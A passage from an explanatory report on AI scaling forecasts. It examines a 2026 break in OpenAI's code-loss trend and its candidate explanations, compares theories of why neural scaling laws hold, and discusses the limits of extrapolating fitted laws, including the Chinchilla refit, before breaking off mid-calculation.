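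It could not produce a fall in 2026, however, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. An experiment by William Liu, linked by the software developer Simon Willison, makes this unlikely for most of the year's models. The token count was 44,794 for all seven models tested from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6, so they probably share a tokenizer. The experiment does not cover GPT-6.2 or the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. A new training objective could also distort the figures. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) mentions training a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps in a text. Either makes it less clear what the model's loss on the next token means.

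A small test sample mostly adds noise. Suppose the gap between two models' losses on a single token has a standard deviation of 1. The average gap over 10,000 independent tokens would have a standard error of 0.01. On METR's line, loss fell by about 0.12 between February and late November, which is twelve times that error. Neighbouring tokens in code are not independent, so the true error would be larger, but only a tiny sample could produce such a fall by chance. Noise could more easily move the date of the break or change the ratio of the two slopes, since both depend on small differences among 13 points.

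Ord also worries that recent models train with more focus on code. Adding code to the training mixture lowers a model's loss on code even if the model has improved at little else. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this on 19 models with published weights, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured their losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all newer than the models' training data, and adjusted for the different tokenizers. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, which is reassuring, although OpenAI may have shifted its mixture further towards code than the developers of those 19 models did. If earlier OpenAI models wrote some of the test code, that alone may also make it easier for newer ones to predict.

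Broad measures of ability are another reason for some doubt. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break at the same time. METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output, and that OpenAI's models have varied in how much of their ability comes from this and how much from a lower pretraining loss.

Measurement problems probably inflated the ratio of 7.1, mainly by making the loss look flatter in the years before the break. They are unlikely to explain the whole fall, because Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, on different data.

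### Larger runs, stored-up research and AI assistance

The simplest explanation comes from gw, a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and then caught up all at once. Around March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw estimates that Spud and GPT-6.2 were five or six months apart. By outside estimates, the largest training runs last three to four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up at least once more in between.

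On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the improvements its staff had found in the meantime, and used chips that had been available for larger runs all along. This explanation doesn't require AI to have done the research. gw calls it "the null hypothesis to beat", without claiming that it is certainly true, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

It fits the other evidence well. Effective compute grew only about 1.4-fold a year before the break, as one would expect from a company that was not scaling up. GPT-4.5 fits less neatly, since a larger run clearly lowered the loss in 2025, but OpenAI's later releases did not build on that result until 2026. Anthropic's steadier curve also fits, because a company without a long gap has less to catch up on.

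The alternative explanation that matters most for superintelligence by 2030 is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. The timing is suggestive, since AI assistance improved a great deal over the same months, but the speed-up seems too small. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, a reaction to METR's assessment of Anthropic, estimates the speed-up from additional AI labour so far at about twofold. Even if all growth in effective compute came from research, and none from chips, doubling the pace of research would only double g, while explaining the break requires g to rise by a factor of 4 to 10. Pachocki also expects any large effect to come later, writing that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable "as soon as 2027".

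An earlier break had nothing to do with AI assistance. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, compares the companies' progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents, but agents were not good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same one-time benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic got it later. The index measures abilities, not pretraining loss, so the comparison is not direct evidence about February 2026, but it shows how easily a delayed improvement at one company can look like a general acceleration.

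So catching up probably explains most of OpenAI's break. AI assistance could matter much more from now on and may well have contributed already, but this record is weak evidence that it did.

### How the gains divide between data and methods

OpenAI's improvements before and after February 2026 could have come from better training data, better methods or both. To convert such gains into effective compute, researchers multiply a run's actual compute by an efficiency factor:

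efficiency factor = (compute the old recipe would need to reach the new model's loss) ÷ (compute the new recipe used)

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example. A company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Its 2025 recipe would have needed 10^26 FLOP, about 3.3 times as much, to do as well.

In practice nobody trains the second model. The company calculates the top number by extrapolating the old recipe's scaling law, so all the uncertainty in that law, including the uncertainty about its floor, carries over to the efficiency factor. OpenAI's fall from 0.91 to 0.76 shows how much the floor matters. As an illustration, I use the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154 for the loss above the floor. The fall then corresponds to about a 6-fold increase in effective compute if the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.3,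 and about a 70-fold increase if it is 0.6. Pachocki acknowledges that the floor is unknown.

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, gives the best-known historical estimate. They used more than 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023 to calculate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. Their 90% interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, which means yearly efficiency gains of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold. That is a lot of uncertainty for a number that many forecasts use as an input.

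Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of data and methods by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit) to UltraFineWeb (a far larger set of pages selected as useful by a trained classifier). They then trained small models on combinations of recipes and texts from different years. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because loss depends partly on how closely a model's training text resembles the test text.

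With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and six years of better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, since a statistical model that simply added the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying the gains gives a total of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

Research on model design still matters. Patel and Han point out that its main contribution has been to make large runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable, running out of memory or becoming too slow. A test with small models cannot detect that. They also expect careful selection of data to matter less for large models, which can learn from mediocre text as well. Selecting too strictly can hurt, because the model then has to read the same text dozens of times. And 10^19 FLOP is about one sixty-thousandth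 of what Chinchilla used in 2022, so the split between data and methods could be quite different at OpenAI's scale.

Ho's rate would give a gain of about 500-fold over six years, compared with Patel and Han's 44-fold. The two studies cover different years and use different tests, but scale may explain much of the gap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They tested the main innovations of those years in small models and could account for less than a 10-fold gain. Other innovations in the literature contributed less than another factor of 10, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

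Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they varied the scale. The transformer has a steeper scaling law than the LSTM, the network design that dominated language modelling before 2017, so its advantage grows with compute. Suppose the old and new designs have exponents b₁ and b₂ and the same loss floor. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the old design's compute shows that the efficiency factor grows as C^(b₂/b₁ − 1). If b₂ is 20% larger than b₁, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the factor by about 1.6, and a 100,000-fold increase multiplies it by ten. If the exponents are equal, the factor is the same at every scale, which is roughly what they found for many other innovations. Once they allowed for scale, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

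A statement such as "methods improve threefold a year" is therefore incomplete without the amount of compute at which it holds. In Davidson's example, the company could instead run its 2026 recipe on the 10^25 FLOP it used in 2025. If the old recipe would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, the factor is 2.5 instead of 3.3. Both comparisons use the same two recipes, so the difference comes from the size of the run.

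This complicates the account of February 2026. If OpenAI's researchers had spent two years finding methods that help mainly at large scale, those methods would have shown little benefit until the company did a large training run. The scale-up and the research would then have produced part of the gain jointly, and there would be no correct way to divide that part between them.

### What would separate the explanations

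OpenAI probably has the data to resolve much of this. Raschka asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date. If the points fell on one smooth curve, larger training runs would be enough to explain the break. If the 2026 models fell well below the curve through the older models, the training recipe must have improved too.

A more informative test would train four models, using the 2025 and 2026 recipes at both the 2025 and 2026 levels of compute. Comparing them would show the effect of scale, the effect of the recipe, and any effect that appears only when both change. Swapping the training data between the two recipes, as Patel and Han did, would also show how much of the recipe's effect comes from the data.

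| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Larger runs after a long gap | The losses lie on one smooth curve when plotted against compute |
| Accumulated human research | The 2026 recipe wins at equal compute, and most of its improvements date from 2024 and 2025 |
| Better data | The 2025 training method gets most of the gain when it uses the 2026 data |
| AI-assisted research | Company records trace many of the improvements to AI, and the pace holds or rises in 2027 |
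| Measurement artefact | The break shrinks on other kinds of text, with loss counted per character |

How fast OpenAI's loss falls in 2027 will also help show which explanation is right. It fell by about 0.06 a year on average from GPT-3.5 to the model with a loss of 0.76. If 2026 was a year of catching up, the pace should drop back towards that average in 2027, unless the company gets another large increase in compute. If AI assistance is the main cause, the loss should keep falling by 0.156 or more a year.

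Neither of METR's lines can safely be extended to 2030. Extending the old line from December 2025 would have predicted a fall of about 0.02 in OpenAI's loss over the following year, but the loss fell by more than 0.1. Extending the new line from 0.76 to the end of 2030 gives a loss of about 0.12. This is almost certainly below the floor, because a model with that loss would predict every token of unseen code with near certainty.

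A scaling law could not have corrected the December 2025 forecast, because it relates loss to compute for one training recipe and doesn't predict when a company will fix its pretraining or find a better recipe. Forecasters have to estimate that date separately, from the pace of research and what they know about the companies. In this case, most of the information they needed was secret.

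## Compare the explanations of why scaling laws hold

A fitted scaling law describes how loss falls with scale but doesn't explain why. The explanation matters to forecasters because whatever makes the law hold also determines when it will stop holding. A good explanation has to account for both the power law and its exponent, which is much smaller than the 0.5 or 1 that older theory predicted.

Several theories can produce small exponents, but they differ on where the exponent comes from. Most derive it from some property of the training data. A more recent group derives it from the network and its training, which would mean that changing the data hardly affects the exponent.

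### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, assume that a network reduces its input to the quantities that matter for the prediction. If d of these can vary independently, each input is a point in a d-dimensional space, called the data manifold. The network approximates a smooth function on that space, and extra parameters let it cut the space into smaller pieces. The exponent follows in four steps:

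1. Cut a d-dimensional cube into N small cubes, roughly one per parameter. Each has a side of length s = N^(−1/d).
2. Let the network fit a linear function inside each small cube. The true function curves away from it by an amount proportional to s².
3. Near its minimum, the loss grows as the square of the prediction error, so the excess loss is proportional to s⁴.
4. Substitute for s. The excess loss is proportional to N^(−4/d).

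The exponent is small because filling a high-dimensional space takes many pieces. Halving the side of each cube requires 2^d times as many parameters, or about 1,000 times as many when d is 10.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this by having a random "teacher" network generate data from 2 to 19 inputs and training "student" networks of many sizes to imitate it. They measured d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' last hidden layer. The measured d matched 4 divided by the exponent almost exactly. The relation also held well for a small image classifier.

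Language models did not fit the theory as well. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for model size implies a dimension, d, of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small version of GPT-2. They reply that 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent, since a function with a simple structure is easier to learn. They showed this with a teacher network that added the outputs of two separate functions, one of three inputs and one of six. The exponent followed the larger function's dimension, not the sum. The reply is sound, but it removes most of the theory's content, because any exponent above 0.044 would be consistent with a d of 90. The measurement is also doubtful, because the method is reliable only up to about 20 dimensions, and it gave about 7 on a single passage of text.

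### A dimension of 53 or 12?

The same formula gives a very different answer for Chinchilla:

- Kaplan: d ≈ 4/0.076 = 53
- Chinchilla: d ≈ 4/0.34 = 12

Both teams trained transformers on web text, so it's hard to believe that one team's text had more than four times as many dimensions. Most of the difference probably comes from the fits, because Kaplan's formula leaves out the irreducible loss and this lowers the exponent. If the Chinchilla formula were exactly right and data were unlimited, the slope of the *total* loss on logarithmic axes would be 0.34 times the share of the loss that lies above the floor:

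| Parameters | Share of loss above the floor | Slope of total loss | Apparent dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 50% | 0.170 | 24 |
| 390 million | 22% | 0.076 | 53 |
| 1.5 billion | 15% | 0.052 | 76 |

The same curve, with a "true" dimension of 12, can therefore appear to have a dimension of 24, 53 or 76, depending on where someone measures the slope. The floor can't be the whole explanation, because these slopes change considerably, while Kaplan's points lay close to one straight line. How Kaplan counted parameters also affected the result.

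Sharma and Kaplan say that the loss on text falls towards a constant, the entropy of the data, so their derivation favours the Chinchilla exponent. But that exponent makes the conflict with the measured dimension worse. The measured value of 90 is 1.7 times the 53 they expected, and more than seven times the 12 that the Chinchilla exponent implies. The formula 4/d therefore fails as an exact formula for language.

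### When one resource is the bottleneck

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended the argument to data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). With D training examples spread over a d-dimensional manifold, the distance from a new example to its nearest neighbour shrinks as D^(−1/d). If the network fits the training examples and varies smoothly between them, the excess loss again falls as roughly the fourth power of that distance. They call this the resolution-limited regime. It applies when the other resource, here model size, is plentiful enough not to limit performance.

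In the variance-limited regime, by contrast, a model of fixed size approaches a limit in its loss as it gets far more data than it needs. The remaining gap comes from the random choice of training examples. The variance of an average over D examples is proportional to 1/D, so the gap shrinks as 1/D whatever the data look like. Similarly, if the data are fixed and the network becomes very wide, the gap shrinks as one over the width.

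In the variance-limited regime, Bahri and colleagues found exponents close to 1 for many combinations of network and dataset, though at tiny scales, such as networks with about 1,000 parameters or training sets of about 100 examples. In the resolution-limited regime, the exponents in their teacher-student experiments again matched 4/d, but they call the relationship "less clear" on standard image datasets. Merging the 100 classes of an image dataset into broader categories left the exponent for data unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it a lot, which suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the task.

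*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) objects that the variance-limited regime has limited relevance as long as developers keep increasing both model size and data. It could become relevant if data ran short. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) adds that the two kinds of scaling always occur together: the resource in short supply has the small, data-dependent exponent, and the plentiful one has an exponent of 1. This gives a practical test for a bottleneck. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports an exponent of about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data, and concludes that its chemistry models mainly lack data. (By the same formula, 0.54 implies at least 7.4 dimensions.)

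With an exponent of 1, the loss falls quickly at first and then levels off. If a company runs out of new text and only widens its model, a tenfold increase in width removes 90% of the gap between the loss and the limit set by the amount of data, and the loss then stays near that limit.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, gives an explanation that does without geometry. The learner in this theory only memorises: it answers correctly if it has seen a feature before and fails if it has not. The error after n examples is the probability that the next feature is new:

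error = Σ θ_i × (1 − θ_i)^n

Suppose the frequency θ_i of the i-th most common feature follows a power law, proportional to i^(−(1+z)). After n examples, the learner has probably seen every feature with a frequency above 1/n, which means the first n^(1/(1+z)) features. The frequencies of the remaining features add up to about n^(−z/(1+z)), and this is the error. When z is 0.1, the exponent is only 0.09. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning but believes it captures a true reason for the laws.

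*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces features with skills, which it calls quanta. A quantum is a piece of knowledge or ability, such as continuing a numbered list, that a network either has or lacks. The paper assumes that networks learn quanta in order of how often each helps predict a token, and that these frequencies follow the same power law.

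- A network that has learned the first n quanta still loses something on every token that needs a later one. Adding up the frequencies of the later quanta gives an excess loss proportional to n^(−z).
- If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N. The exponent for model size is therefore z.
- If a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, n is proportional to D^(1/(1+z)), as in Hutter's model. The exponent for data is z/(1+z).

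"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested whether this could happen in a real network, using a dataset of 500 small puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to tell whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law with z = 0.4. The networks learned each puzzle quite suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly because the jumps came at different times. The theory predicted the exponents less accurately. For training steps, it predicted 0.29, but the experiment gave about 0.45.

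The test on language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted well and grouped them by how each would change the model's parameters, expecting tokens that rely on the same skill to call for similar changes. Many groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continue a sequence of numbers. Group size fell with rank at a slope of −1.24, compared with the −1.08 they expected from the model's scaling exponent. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so z could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. That range includes both Kaplan's 0.076 and Chinchilla's 0.34, so the test does little to show which is right.

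The theory also predicts that the exponent for data is smaller than the one for model size, which is easier to check. Given Chinchilla's model-size exponent of 0.34, it predicts 0.25 for data, fairly close to the published 0.28. But when Besiroglu and colleagues refit the Chinchilla data in 2024, they got 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for data, where the theory predicts 0.26. Sharma and Kaplan also noted that data exponents are slightly larger than model-size exponents in almost all published cases. Michaud and colleagues looked at exponents from many studies and found them too messy to settle whether the prediction holds.

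*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a fix called the Domino model, in which each skill takes about the same time to learn. This makes the exponents for training steps and model size equal, which is closer to published results. A deeper problem is that the loss on most tokens improves gradually over several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues have to assume that these tokens depend on many skills at once, and they admit that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

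### The spectrum of the data

Physicists and statisticians have looked for models simple enough to solve exactly. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) generate artificial data that vary along M directions. The amounts of variation along these directions, listed from largest to smallest, form the data's spectrum, which they set to follow a power law. The learner receives N random mixtures of these directions, with N smaller than M, and fits a linear model.

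Roughly speaking, N features capture the N strongest directions and miss the rest. If the variation along direction i is proportional to i^(−(1+z)), the missing part is

Σ from N+1 to M of i^(−(1+z)) ≈ (N^(−z) − M^(−z))/z

As long as N is far below M, the second term hardly matters and the loss falls as N^(−z). The theory of quanta uses the same sum, with skills in place of directions. The dimension theory is related too, since Bahri and colleagues show that for smooth functions the manifold's dimension limits how slowly the spectrum can fall. These three theories are therefore less independent than they appear.

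*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) adds training time to this kind of model. This matters because developers stop training long before an AI model has learned all it could.

The main objection to these models is that their features are fixed in advance, whereas a language model learns its own. Bahri and colleagues found that learned features scaled noticeably better than random ones, and *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) extends the solvable models to learned features. With that extension the mathematics may still apply, but the exponent no longer depends on the raw data alone.

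A second objection is that the assumed power law in the data doesn't seem to be necessary for scaling laws, though it may be sufficient. *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory* (2024), a follow-up to the work of Maloney and colleagues, calls power-law data a necessary condition. But Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, observed power-law scaling on data with no explicit power law, such as random walks on graphs.

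### An exponent calculated from text

All the theories so far contain a quantity, such as d or z, that is hard to measure in language. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, use two that can be measured:

- The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−c).
- The next token becomes easier to predict as the context gets longer. The remaining uncertainty falls towards its floor as n^(−g).

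In a dataset of P tokens, random noise in any measured correlation is about 1/√P. A model can learn from a token n places back only if the correlation at that distance is larger than the noise. Setting n^(−c) equal to 1/√P gives the longest useful context, n = P^(1/(2c)). Substituting this length into the second rule gives an excess loss proportional to P^(−g/(2c)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-written children's stories, they measured g = 0.325 and c = 0.88, which predict an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the values were 0.265 and 0.94, which predict 0.141. They then trained small transformers on increasing amounts of each dataset, and the losses fell at close to the predicted rates. This is the most impressive test of any of the theories because the predictions were not fitted to the learning curves.

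But this explanation has limits. Cagnetta and colleagues could estimate g only from the losses of trained models, because counting every possible context is infeasible, though several types of model gave consistent values. The longest useful context in their experiments was a few tens of tokens. Leading models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more, and nobody has tested the formula at that scale. The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to make good use of every token within its useful context. The experiments support this for small transformers, but Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for shallow networks.

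*Do Quantum Models Scale Like LLMs?* (2026) gives some indirect support. For models trained on simulated measurements of a quantum system, a Chinchilla-style formula fit well near a critical point but did not work as a general law for the system. The paper suggests that scaling laws appear most clearly when the dependencies in the data span many scales, as they do in language.

### Many features in few dimensions

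*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) instead explains scaling laws by how the network represents tokens and concepts. A language model represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width, usually a few thousand. It has to fit more than 50,000 tokens and even more concepts into that m-dimensional space. Only m directions can all be at right angles to each other, so the model uses directions that overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and the overlaps cause errors.

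The size of the overlaps follows from geometry. The squared components of a random unit vector in m dimensions add up to 1, so its average squared overlap with any one axis is 1/m. Since the loss depends on squared errors, the part of it due to overlaps is also proportional to 1/m. This argument does not use the frequencies of the features.

Liu and colleagues tested this with a small network that had to compress and then recover a long list of features, using a training setting to control how much the features overlapped. When the network represented only the most common features, without overlap, the loss depended on the frequencies, as in the theory of quanta, and its exponent was about z. When the network represented all the features by letting them overlap, the exponent for width stayed near 1 for a wide range of frequencies. It rose to about 2z only when z was above 0.5, and z is close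 to 0 for tokens in real text.

They then examined four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The overlaps shrank roughly as 1/m, and the loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, objects that the overlap measurements cover only the model's last layer and do not identify what makes the loss fall across the whole network. The objection seems right. Liu and colleagues had already acknowledged that they hadn't solved even their small model rigorously, and that other layers must contribute to the loss.

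Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, respond with a fuller formula:

L = a/τ^(1/3) + b/m + c/ℓ + L₀

Here ℓ is the number of layers, L₀ is the irreducible loss, and τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. The exponent of 1/3 on τ comes from the last step of the network, which turns scores into probabilities. As the model becomes more confident, the corrections it receives from training shrink. The 1/ℓ term assumes that the layers do similar work with independent errors, which average out.

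The familiar scaling laws follow from this formula. The number of parameters, N, is about 12m²ℓ, and the best shape keeps m and ℓ in proportion, so both grow as N^(1/3) and the loss falls as N^(−1/3). If each training step uses fresh text, the exponent for data is also about 1/3. With the best split of compute between parameters and data, N and D each grow as C^(1/2), so the exponent for compute is 1/6. The corresponding Chinchilla values are 0.34 for parameters, 0.28 for data and 0.154 for compute.

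The match is good but not conclusive. The published data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 lie on either side of 1/3, and many other theories could predict a number in that range. For the Pythia family of open models, Liu and Gore estimated the width term, the depth term and the floor from only six models. They describe the theory as a hypothesis that still needs verification. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) gives a rival account of width. It solves a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone, and derives a law for width that *does* depend on token frequencies. The law closely matches experiments on two text datasets.

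### How to tell the theories apart

A good power-law fit can't show which of these theories is right, because they all predict a power law. A better experiment would change the statistics of the training text and see whether the exponent changes. The exponent should change if it comes from the dimension, the skills or the correlations in the data, but if Liu and Gore are right, only the constants a, b and c should change.

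Existing evidence is mixed. The image experiments with added noise favour the explanation that the exponents depend on the data. Hoffmann's finding that the best model size grows with compute at nearly the same rate on web text and on code doesn't show that the exponents are fixed, because that rate depends only on the *ratio* of the exponents for model size and data. If a new dataset halved both exponents, the rate would stay the same.

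Liu and Gore suggest that both sides could be right at different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are vague, and the exponent depends on the data, as Cagnetta and colleagues found. Later, the predictions become sharp and the exponent rises to about 1/3. This would explain why the exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 in small experiments are lower than Chinchilla's. They might also be lower because Cagnetta and colleagues appear to have fitted their power laws to the whole loss without subtracting a floor, which tends to lower an exponent.

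Which explanation is right makes little difference to a forecast as long as the scaling law holds. If effective compute grows tenfold a year for four years, an exponent of 1/6 leaves 22% of today's excess loss, and Chinchilla's exponent of 0.154 leaves 24%. The explanations differ much more on how the law would stop holding.

### How the law would end

| Theory | What sets the exponent | What could end or bend the law |
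|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the data | The number of independent quantities, d | The model has to resolve further dimensions |
| Skills in order of frequency | How quickly skills become rarer | Skills run out, or are too rare in the data to learn |
| Spectrum of the data | How quickly the variation falls off | The spectrum changes slope or stops |
| Statistics of text | Correlations and the value of longer context | Correlations weaken at a different rate over long distances |
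| Superposition | Geometry and the training process | Width stops growing, or a new design changes the mechanism |

In the dimension theory, the range over which the law holds grows exponentially with d, which would explain why it has lasted so long for language. Sharma and Kaplan mention one way the exponent could drop. The manifold might be like a pancake, wide in some directions and thin in others. A small model would resolve only the wide directions. After that, models could improve only by resolving the thin ones too, which would raise d and lower the exponent. If d rose from 12 to 24, the exponent would halve.

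In Hutter's model, the error falls faster than the power law as the skills left to learn run out. With a finite number of features, the decline eventually becomes exponential. Hutter saw this in the words of a real book, where the error at large n dropped below the fitted line. In the rough calculation above, the loss in the solvable models also falls below the power law. With z = 0.34, it is already 46% lower when N reaches a tenth of M. In both cases, the power law ends because the model has learned nearly everything it can, and the loss reaches its floor sooner than the law predicts.

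The skills may instead exist but have too few examples in the data, in which case a larger model would not help. If z is 0.34, then according to the theory of quanta, halving the excess loss takes about 8 times as many parameters and 15 times as much data, so data would probably run short first. Liu and Gore disagree. They think the number of training steps limits pretraining, and that developers could keep lowering the loss by reusing text if it is good and varied enough.

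The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues suggests where the scaling law for data may break. In the Wikipedia text, correlations weakened at one rate up to a distance of about 32 tokens and at another beyond that. They used only the first rate because their datasets were too small for the second to matter. If the theory holds at larger scales, the exponent for data should change once the useful context is longer than about 32 tokens. Doubling the useful context takes about 3.7 times as much data, so a somewhat larger experiment could test this.

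Liu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that scaling by width "is reaching its limits" because making models wider had become inefficient. They noted that models between 70 and 700 billion parameters seemed to have grown mainly by adding layers. In Liu and Gore's later formula, width accounts for a third of the excess loss at the best split of compute, depth for a sixth and limited training for half. If width stopped growing, the loss could still fall, but the part due to width would remain. Liu and Gore also expect that a different design or training method could have better exponents, which would make the loss fall faster than the current law predicts.

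### What no theory has predicted for the largest models

No one has used a theory to predict the scaling exponent of a leading company's model before the company measured it. Cagnetta and colleagues have come closest, with small models trained on simple text. Liu and Gore propose fixed exponents that should apply to any current transformer, so their proposal can be tested on each new model family. However, they made it after the Chinchilla results were well known.

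The theories explain the irreducible loss even less well. Each describes how the loss approaches this floor but takes the floor's value as given. Liu and Gore fitted that value, L₀, to the measured losses, just as Hoffmann and colleagues fitted E. Nobody can calculate the irreducible loss for OpenAI's code, so estimates of the company's gains in effective compute remain very uncertain.

It is also unknown where a break would come. Each theory ties it to a quantity, such as the number of skills or the length of the spectrum, that nobody has measured for the text that leading companies train on. The theories give forecasters reason to think that a power law is a natural result of learning from complicated data and could continue through 2030, but no reason to rule out a break in 2027.

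## Judge how far a scaling law can be extrapolated

Whichever theory of scaling is right, forecasters have to estimate the law's constants from past training runs and apply them to future ones. Those estimates may be wrong, and even if they are right, the curve may change shape beyond the last measurement. More runs reduce the errors in the constants but can't rule out a change of shape.

### Different curves through the same points

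A scaling law with a low floor and a small exponent can look almost the same as one with a high floor and a large exponent, because in both the loss falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The two curves separate clearly only when the loss gets close to the higher floor, usually well beyond the runs used for the fit.

Researchers normally fit a scaling law by running a search from many starting sets of constants and keeping the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) looked for other constants that fit at least as well, using four published sets of runs, and then extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The most extreme fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

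Part of the disagreement arises because the standard method often misses the best fit. Its fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But a better search doesn't always remove the disagreement. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits that disagreed 75-fold even though both were provably within 1% of the lowest possible fitting error.

One of the four sets was Delphi, whose developers had predicted the loss of their largest run to within 0.2%, also at 300 times the compute. The two results are compatible because the factors of 14 to 146 compare the most extreme fits, and because the curve is so flat at large scale that a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in compute. For example, with the refitted Chinchilla constants given below, a 0.2% error in loss at 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute corresponds to a 1.6-fold error in compute.

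*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that an error in the exponent matters more the further one extrapolates, in proportion to the logarithm of the distance. If the exponent for model size is off by 0.02, making the model 32 times larger adds an error of about 7% to the part of the loss caused by limited model size. An error in the floor stays the same in absolute terms while the loss above the floor shrinks, so the floor error eventually dominates. Lourie and colleagues saw this when they fitted the same law to several independent samples of 128 small runs. The curves agreed well near the data, but the estimated floors varied widely. They advise against choosing between two training methods by extrapolating both curves a long way, because that amounts to comparing two unreliable floors.

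A scaling law's accuracy also depends on which runs it is fitted to. When Videau and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to the full range of one set of runs, its error for the largest models was 2.5%. When they fitted it to an L-shaped selection of those runs, the error was 9.8%.

### The Chinchilla refit

The best-known scaling law in AI contained a fitting mistake for two years. Hoffmann and colleagues had not published the data behind it, so Besiroglu and colleagues checked it by recovering 245 runs from a chart in the original paper. They read model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour, which gave the loss to within about 0.01. They left out five runs with very little training data for their model size, and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

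They found two errors:

- **Rounding.** The paper gave the exponent for data as 0.28, but the paper's source file had 0.2849. For a typical run of 100 billion tokens, this rounding raises the predicted loss from limited data by about 13%.
- **Stopping too early.** Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the fitting error over their runs instead of adding it up. Averaging made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so their optimizer stopped before it reached the best constants. One of the paper's lead authors later confirmed this.

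Stopping early also made the results look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would take about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team probably did fewer than 500.

The two versions, with the original constants unrounded, are:

- Original: L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849
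- Refit: L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Consider a run with 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute, or 5.9 × 10^26 FLOP. If model size and data grow equally, each increases by a factor of √1,000, or about 31.6. That gives 2.2 trillion parameters and 44 trillion tokens. The loss above the floor is then

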